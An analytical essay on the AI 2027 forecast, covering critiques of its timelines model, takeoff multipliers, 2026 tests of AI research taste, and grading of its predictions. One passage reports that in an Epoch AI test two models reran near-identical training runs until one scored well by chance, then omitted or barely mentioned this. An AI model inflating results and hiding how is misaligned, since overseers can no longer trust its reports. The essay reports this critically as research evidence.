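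Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, noticed this soon after publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues report his objection that, in the model, even "a sloth with an abacus" would produce AGI within a few years. He ran the group's own program with a 15-nanosecond starting horizon. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026. That critique, by a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, is the most thorough examination of the model. titotal took up Johnson's point and showed that the group's formula must reach infinity whatever the starting level. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number as the horizon.

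Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that their implementation was "quick-and-dirty" and that they should have made its influence clearer, but they argue that nobody should apply it to a sloth. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) say they think doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a far shorter horizon should also start with a far longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

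This is a good answer to the sloth, but a larger problem remains. Once a run is superexponential, its result depends mostly on two numbers. One is a compromise between conflicting trends. The other, the 10%, had no uncertainty range in the April version, although changing it to 5% delays Lifland's threshold by more than a year. Lifland told Filan that he had set it crudely, as a figure that seemed roughly reasonable.

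### Is there a reason to expect acceleration?

Lifland and Jurkovic offered the faster trend since 2024 as evidence. They also argued that, for a person, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Long tasks depend on planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing mistakes, and someone who can do this for a month has most of the skills needed for two. They admitted that this might not carry over to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on reasoning.

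titotal doubts that it carries over. Tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones, which should matter a great deal to systems that learn from examples. The recent speed-up might also be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents. Even if it lasts, a faster steady trend would explain it as well as an accelerating one.

Another argument in the supplement was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay probably weakens the case, because it makes recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

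The most ambitious argument is that the trend has to bend upwards at some point. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because its success rate never drops below 80% at any length, and steady doubling can't produce an infinite horizon in a finite time. The April supplement mentioned this argument only in a footnote and questioned it there, and titotal objected that it was the only argument for an infinite curve and that the forecasters themselves would not endorse it.

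By December they did endorse it. Lifland and Kokotajlo think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "horizon". An infinite horizon is absurd if the term measures a task's inherent difficulty, because some tasks will always be too hard. If it measures how long a person would take, the AI only has to match what people can do. They now say they should have assigned acceleration a probability above 45%, and Lifland told Filan he puts it at about 90%.

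I find the argument for acceleration persuasive for long tasks, but the forecast depends on acceleration starting early. Lifland himself expects it to become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months, but the model applied it from 15 minutes. When he estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula, he concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short tasks. He kept it because he found no better one that was as simple.

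Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately fit the same past data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this problem was unavoidable for now, because forecasters have no trend that they all agree how to extend.

titotal had shown how wide the choice is by drawing six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, provided that the reader accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of them. METR's own steady trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A steady trend at the recent pace gets there in 2027 and 2029. A gently accelerating curve reaches them in 2029 and 2031, and one that levels off never reaches either. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this passage so much that they said it would have been at home on their own blog.

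### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland relied more on the second method, which depends less on the accelerating curve. It starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as making a piece of model code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic ask when an AI will score 1.5 on five of these tasks, roughly the average they think the best human could reach with eight hours per task. They then list the gaps that would remain between that AI and a superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch gave their own estimates.

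| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they have overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

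The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The FutureSearch forecasters are the most optimistic about longer tasks, but they expect trouble with the messier parts of the job, such as work with a vague brief, no tests, and many colleagues who want different and changing things. A time horizon measures those parts badly, so this disagreement is more informative than the one about the curve.

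The host of AI Explained raised a similar objection. He told Lifland that AI systems could master every public benchmark and still lack specialists' private data and unwritten know-how. He also thinks 80% reliability is far too low for anything that has to run unsupervised. The two forecasters called their 80% figure highly uncertain but gave it no range in the model.

titotal found a more basic problem with the first step. The supplement contains a graph in which an S-shaped curve, fitted to past RE-Bench scores, reaches 1.5 in 2026. To draw it, the forecasters had to assume a maximum score of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve implied that AI had almost stopped improving already. Nor did the simulation use the curve. Each forecaster typed in a date range by hand, and Jurkovic's peaked in 2025, earlier than the range on the graph.

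At first titotal accused the group of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, but they were in a table, and he corrected the accusation and apologised. Lifland and Kokotajlo defend adjusting a curve by judgement and think an assumed ceiling is better than a fit that contradicts known human scores. But they agree that the text wasn't clear and basically accept that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. They had kept it because they ran out of time, and they dropped it from the model that replaced this one.

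### What the corrections did to the forecast

These were the published forecasts for the superhuman coder, as medians with 80% intervals. The last row gives each forecaster's overall view, which accounts for factors the models leave out.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
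| Overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland revised his own figures in May 2025, and credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The biggest change was to account for diminishing returns. In the April model, an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the speed of progress. But as researchers use up the easy discoveries, the same effort yields less, so progress speeds up by less than research does. Correcting this added 13 months to the trend method's forecast and eight to the other's. Lifland also gave the 10% figure an uncertainty range, which changed each median by only a month. With all the changes, his medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030.

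Another error emerged when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that help from AI had made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3–30%, and only for algorithms. A bug in the program made the progress multiplier rise incorrectly over time. In Lifland's version, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder was 3.06 instead of the 1.87 he intended. Fixing this bug alone delayed his median by nine months.

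With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits METR's past data much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that this is partly luck, since they hadn't checked the model against past data before publishing it. They also admit that a check would have exposed the bug. They paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the trend method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider such changes normal for a young field, and mention that fixing one error in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson would bring its median forward by about ten years. That is a fair defence of their competence, but also a reason to be wary of all models of this kind, including the corrected one.

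The forecasters reject the word "bad" in the critique's title. They write that they never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that the alternative to a rough model is "vibes" alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, also thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique's technical work but finds its philosophical conclusions overconfident.

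I think the model was sound enough to show that 2027 was possible on assumptions some informed people hold, but not to distinguish 2027 from 2030, because corrections its makers accept shift the forecast by most of that gap. The group has since added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The graph that didn't come from the model

Most readers never opened the supplement, but the AI 2027 website displayed a graph of METR's data with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph. When OpenAI released new models that spring, both pointed out that the results were in line with the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to call.

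titotal discovered that neither method had produced the curve. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, not 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early models that would have made the fit look worse. The group said their horizons were too short to be meaningful. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

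Later the group found that the curve didn't even match its caption. Because of another bug, the 15% applied to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon rather than each doubling of the horizon. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised and put a corrected graph on the website. They had intended a simplified picture of the story's trajectory, and Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run but ran out of time.

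They still think titotal makes too much of it. The published curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so comparing the new results with the real model would have made its forecast look better. This is true, but it only concerns how fast the horizon was doubling that year. They acknowledge that those results gave little evidence of whether the doublings were getting shorter, which was the assumption that most needed support.

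### Why the story follows the mode

In the May 2025 update, 2027 was the most likely single year in one of Lifland's models and about as likely as 2028 in the other. Both models' medians were later than 2027 because the distributions had long tails that ran past 2050.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain part of the gap with the crash, the war over Taiwan and the unrest that the story leaves out. With a 30% chance of each, and if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 34%, while the chance of a crash alone is about 15% (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7). A future with no shocks is therefore more likely than any other particular combination, even though the chance of at least one shock is about 66%. A median accounts for all these futures, including those that a single story has to leave out.

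The example simplifies the real case by treating the shocks as independent. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a crash, so the real chance of at least one shock is lower than 66%. The smooth date is also the most likely one only if the delays differ in length. If all three shocks caused the same delay, the most likely date would be the one with exactly one shock, at 44%.

The models assume no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies. Lifland thought that most of what they leave out would cause delay, so his overall median is two to three years later than his models' median.

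The mode has its own weakness in that it hardly responds to the evidence here. It stayed in 2026 when Johnson cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. When titotal removed the speed-up from AI research in the second method, Lifland's median moved by four years, but the mode did not move. The date therefore reflects little about how capable AI is now or how much it helps researchers, even though its stability can look like robustness.

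A LessWrong reader objected in *Comments on AI 2027* that the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, so by their own account the warning would look false just before people needed it. The reply defended 2027 as the mode, the single most likely year, and added that the 2033 figure came from FutureSearch, whose forecasters didn't write the story. This shows that the title was honest but doesn't resolve the reader's worry about timing, because Lifland's overall median implied that 2027 would probably end without a superhuman coder.

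## Could automated coding lead to superintelligence within a year?

The timelines model stops at the superhuman coder. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a second model to estimate how long the remaining steps to superintelligence would take, assuming the coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The median estimate is about a year, which puts superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

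The model assumes that the company gets no more computing power for training. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to know whether better software would be enough on its own, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to mass-produce.

### A century of research in a year

The model has four milestones. The first is the superhuman coder, with people still mostly choosing the experiments. The second, the superhuman AI researcher, can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher and has the same thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers as the coder. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher, is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the margin between that person and the median researcher. The fourth, superintelligence, exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every intellectual task.

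For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need without any help from AI. They also estimate the progress multiplier at the start and end of the step. A simulation combines the two (80% intervals in brackets):

| Step | Time for humans alone | Progress multiplier | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
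| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the step from coder to researcher, and suppose that it needs four years of human work. With a multiplier fixed at 5, it would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or almost ten months. But the AI improves along the way, and the multiplier climbs to 25. If it grows exponentially with the share of the work completed, then *H* years of human work take

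*T* = *H* × (1/*A* − 1/*B*) ÷ ln(*B*/*A*)

years, where *A* is the multiplier at the start and *B* the multiplier at the end. That gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years. Two years' worth of work take a little over three months, and the other two take six weeks. The simulation's median is slightly shorter because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

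The same formula reproduces the other two results in the table, so the last 95 years of work take about eight weeks. The three medians add up to nine months, but the overall median is longer because medians of such lopsided distributions don't add.

The forecast timeline is so short mainly because the multiplier rises. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of human work would take almost 24 years. If it reached 25 and stayed there, the last two steps would still take about four and a half years. Automated coding alone would therefore take far longer than a year to lead to superintelligence. The forecast depends on AI also becoming far better than people at deciding what to try.

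### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and choose what to do next. Faster coding would help with this indirectly. A company could give all its chips to its best team for a while, because the chips would no longer sit idle while that team wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. They multiply this by 1.2 to 2 for smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for fewer bugs and wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They then reduce the gain by up to a fifth because all the copies of the AI would share the same blind spots. Multiplying these estimates gives 5.8, slightly above the 5 they chose.

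AI 2027 applied this method to the superhuman AI researcher and got 417, but rejected that figure because it "feels too high". It acknowledges that this also casts some doubt on the 5.

For the AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would progress at 60% of their normal pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The loss of diversity cuts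 the total by about half, to 26 times the normal pace.

Another estimate starts from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gives 24. The two results are close, but they aren't independent because both use the factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The last two multipliers depend even more on that survey. Its respondents estimated that a company staffed only by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers, solely because of better research taste, the ability to pick informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such jumps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence,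 the forecasters multiply this by another 8.

This extends a pattern among human colleagues to minds unlike any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by pointing out that research taste varies hugely between people and shows no sign of levelling off at the top. It would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive were also the best possible one. That is a good reason to expect some room above the human range, but it doesn't show how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets far from shore.

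The simulation treats all four multipliers as exact, so the very wide range in its results comes only from uncertainty about the human-only times. Including uncertainty about the multipliers would widen the range further.

### How quickly do the easy ideas run out?

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what an automated coder might lack to become an automated researcher. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. They gave a 30% chance that these environments would also need much more computing power, and another 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem, such as a need for new training methods because research, unlike code, is not easy to check. Either of the last two cases would take people around five years.

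The 19 years for the next step come from a rule about diminishing returns. The forecasters assume that it takes ten years of research, at the pace of 2025, to build an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and five more to match its best. That second step increases total research by half, from 10 years to 15. Becoming a superintelligent researcher is twice as big a jump, so the total has to grow by half twice more. That makes 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than the 15 already done. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years for the next step instead of 19, and the step would take 11 months with AI instead of under four.

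Economists who study this question summarise diminishing returns in a number called *r*, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and progress is proportional to their ability. If *r* is 1, each doubling of total research takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

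| Estimate of *r* | Whose | Time for each doubling of total research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | An eighth of the one before |
| 2 | Tom Davidson in 2022 | Half the one before |
| 1.2 | Davidson by spring 2025 | 13% less than the one before |
| Near or below 1 | Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett | About the same or longer |

Davidson still thought in 2025 that full automation had a 50% chance of compressing three years of normal progress into one. That would be dramatic, but much less so than compressing a century into a year. Erdil and Barnett, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, expect any explosion to end before software becomes even ten times as efficient, because research also needs data and computing power.

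Kokotajlo and Lifland get a higher number partly because they measure progress differently. Davidson mainly looked at how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland look at how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new result, and in some cases no amount would be enough. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess engines. Davidson's measure does miss this kind of progress, but they admit that it is harder to measure, so their higher number rests largely on intuition.

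The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is much too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates from the best current data that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies have to spend exponentially more to keep up the pace, so better AI may be needed just to avoid a slowdown. Naam still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

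His estimate counts heavily against the claim that an explosion has already begun. It is less relevant to the period that Kokotajlo and Lifland model, in which AI chooses the experiments and the feedback should be stronger, but they also have the least data for that period. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, consider the evidence on both sides weaker than most people realise, and call for experiments to replace the guesses.

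### The slowest part

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, considers AI 2027 the best-researched argument for short timelines, although his own are much longer. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, he objected that a process speeds up only as much as its slowest part allows. Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job gets *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets

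1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Imagine a research project with 90 days of coding and 10 days of planning. If AI does the coding 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, so it is only about 9 times faster. Even instant coding could not make it more than 10 times faster.

The discussion in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies this to the scenario. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at 40, and about as good or worse at the last 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. By the same reasoning, research can go 250 times faster only if no more than 0.4% of the work is limited to human speed, and 2,000 times faster only if no more than 0.05% is.

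Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this misreads the milestones. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 already accounts for all the work that people still do. A superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best human at every part of the job, and 30 times faster, so an AI with ten weak spots would not yet qualify. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman agreed that he had misunderstood the milestones. He still had trouble accepting the very high multipliers, but allowed that this might be a failure of his intuition.

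The weak spots still matter because they determine when the milestone arrives. If AI systems keep improving unevenly, the last few activities could delay the superhuman researcher long after coding is automated, and the multiplier would stay near 5 until then. Newman made a related criticism by invoking Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that a forecast that resembles a plan probably shares the optimism of plans and may need correcting for it.

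Kokotajlo and Lifland also answer Amdahl's law by arguing that better judgement reduces the number of tasks. Suppose a team needs 20 week-long experiments to find one improvement. If an AI picks so well that 4 are enough, progress is five times faster, even though each experiment takes as long as before. According to the discussion that gives the 100-fold limit, good choices can compensate in this way to some extent. The survey of eight friends was supposed to establish how far.

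### Not enough chips

Greenblatt thinks the main question is whether there would be enough computing power for experiments. Once AI does all the thinking, researchers are no longer scarce, but every experiment still has to run on a chip. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but the same datacentres as before, experiments would wait a long time to run.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. He points out that about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But companies were also buying many more chips then, and some sceptics think the algorithms improved largely because researchers were learning to use larger machines. If they're right, the progress since 2020 doesn't show how much algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

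Kokotajlo and Lifland offer better evidence when they point to salaries. AI companies pay their top researchers enormous sums, which would make little sense if progress depended only on computing power. The salaries show that talent is worth a lot at the current ratio of researchers to chips, but not what one more researcher would be worth to a company that already had a million.

The group later moved some way towards the sceptics on the related question of when coding will be fully automated. In December 2025 it replaced both of its models with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less in the years before then.

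### The view that AI is a normal technology

Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI research from those that slow the use of AI in the rest of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, takeoff lasts decades.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a timeline of decades in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy slowly because factories had to reorganise around it. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a longer, smoother path to powerful AI and recommend policies to help bring it about, while AI 2027 only predicts. They also think test scores exaggerate what AI can do. GPT-4 reportedly outscored 90% of people who took the bar exam, but that reveals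 very little about whether it could practise law.

Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would do little to slow a takeoff inside one company, which can use a new model for research the day it finishes training. The bar exam is more relevant, because an AI could also do very well on research tests without being able to do research. In that case, the superhuman researcher would be further away than we would expect from the scores.

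"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", the AI Futures Project's reply in July 2025, argued that professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions, and that nothing sets a firm limit on how fast AI research can go. In November, people from both sides published a joint text in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The remaining disagreement is about when AI will be able to do research as well as people, which experiments can test.

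### Tests of AI researchers in 2026

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured research taste directly. They gave 20 AI models eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote the code for all of them, so that a model couldn't do well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two per problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each.

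They express taste as a multiplier on computing power, so a model that matches the expert's result with half as many chip-hours has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. At the recent rate, it would rise from 2.3 to 10 in a little over six months. In the takeoff forecast, a tenfold advantage in taste is roughly the difference between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one.

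There are reasons not to read the result that way. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no acceleration when they compared final scores, regardless of how quickly a model reached them. By that measure, the models' performance relative to experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures come from the same runs but can differ this much because an expert's score may rise quickly at first and then level off. When it does, a slightly better result can translate into a large saving of chip-hours. The tasks also have quick feedback and easily checked results, and the models didn't have to find a problem worth solving.

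Jaffe and Sherburn calculated how the result would change the forecast of the AI Futures Project's newer model if it held for real research and the trend continued. The probability that better taste alone would be enough for runaway progress would rise from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a quantity that, until 2026, was estimated mostly from surveys.

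*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to devise a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

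Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them. A company that automated its research with such models would have to check everything they reported, and would lose much of the time it had saved.

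This test covered a single, difficult invention. Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success, but many human projects with the same budget would also have failed. Still, newer models that already knew the method did not fully match it either. One of them, Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of about 1.7 in TasteVal, roughly level with the best experts. In Epoch AI's test, it tried to rebuild the published method but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments.

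Two other studies suggest the same. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* based its conclusion on two case studies, and warned that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in four fields. The agents were better at identifying where a field was heading than at turning that into the concrete approaches people chose, and overall they fell well short of human taste. But agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, because it penalizes an AI for having a better idea than theirs.

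Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander when AI 2027 came out, now finds the evidence for a fast takeoff more persuasive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped him with the essay. Patel begins with METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. He also argues from AI's rapid progress in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

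AI research is only partly like that. A training method produces a score, but Epoch AI's test showed that a model can raise the score without discovering anything. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this difficulty in 2025, when they gave a 30% chance that the gap between coder and researcher would be a scientific problem. In that case, people would need about five years to close it. The coder's multiplier of 5 would reduce that to about a year, assuming no further speed-up along the way, and the fastest part of the takeoff could begin only after that.

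## How accurate has the scenario been so far?

Nobody can grade the takeoff in AI 2027 yet, because it happens during 2027 in the story. But the dated predictions start in mid-2025, and by December 2026 superintelligence was only about a year away in the story. Its quantitative predictions for 2025 mostly overestimated the pace of progress. It was right about coding agents but wrong about China, public opinion and how far one company would pull ahead. Its authors moved their own forecasts later at the end of 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026.

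### The pace score

The group graded its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace score, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, for example, AI company valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out, reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

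Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the scores by category and got about 65% overall. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They prefer to weight by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI will be able to do with it. That seems sensible, and it gives the lowest of the three scores.

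They turn the score into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. If the scenario's takeoff runs from January to December 2027, it starts 21 months after publication and ends after 32. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the real takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

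A note added in July 2026 raised the score to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. But they had dropped the oldest predictions, including one about a coding benchmark that was badly wrong and some about computing power that were successful, so part of the change from February may come from the new selection.

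The method assumes that the world is following the story's path at a different speed. This assumption is hard to test so far, because the story's unusual claims start in 2027. A forecaster who expected existing trends to continue until then and flatten afterwards could have scored just as well. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

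### Hits and misses

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real problems in open-source software. Scores rose only about a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted.

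AI 2027's accuracy on METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast curve is used. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph on the website. The first comparison is the fairer test of the model, but the public saw the graph, and a reader who had used it to follow events would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

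The group also scored "uplift", which is how much faster AI makes research on AI software, and found it well behind the scenario. This score is a poor measure of how quickly uplift grew, because the group's starting estimate was wrong. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said it now puts uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year. The group still has very little data on the absolute level of uplift.

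Computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet used substantially more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They are very unsure, because companies no longer disclose these figures.

The scenario's descriptions have been more accurate than its numerical predictions. It correctly predicted that personal assistants that order food or book trips would go on sale in 2025 but that few people would use them. It also correctly predicted that the use of coding agents would grow quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo think coding agents may even have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. They also acknowledge that some of the accuracy was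 easy to achieve, since a long passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

AI 2027 predicted that AI in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Gemini telling a user to die. It is doubtful whether this held, because in July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. The prediction excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, but users only partly provoked this incident. A reader of the grading pointed out a more important gap, which is that nobody can score the story's claims about alignment in the same way, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has the goals its developers wanted.

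The political chapters did worst. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as the group could tell, China had neither merged its AI companies' research nor made computing power an overriding priority. Harms had doubted both China's awakening and the large lead for one American company, and events have supported Harms on these two points, which are important to the plot. The technical gap with China was closer to the prediction. The story puts China's best model six months behind, and one index of AI capability put it about four months behind. The group suspects the true gap was larger.

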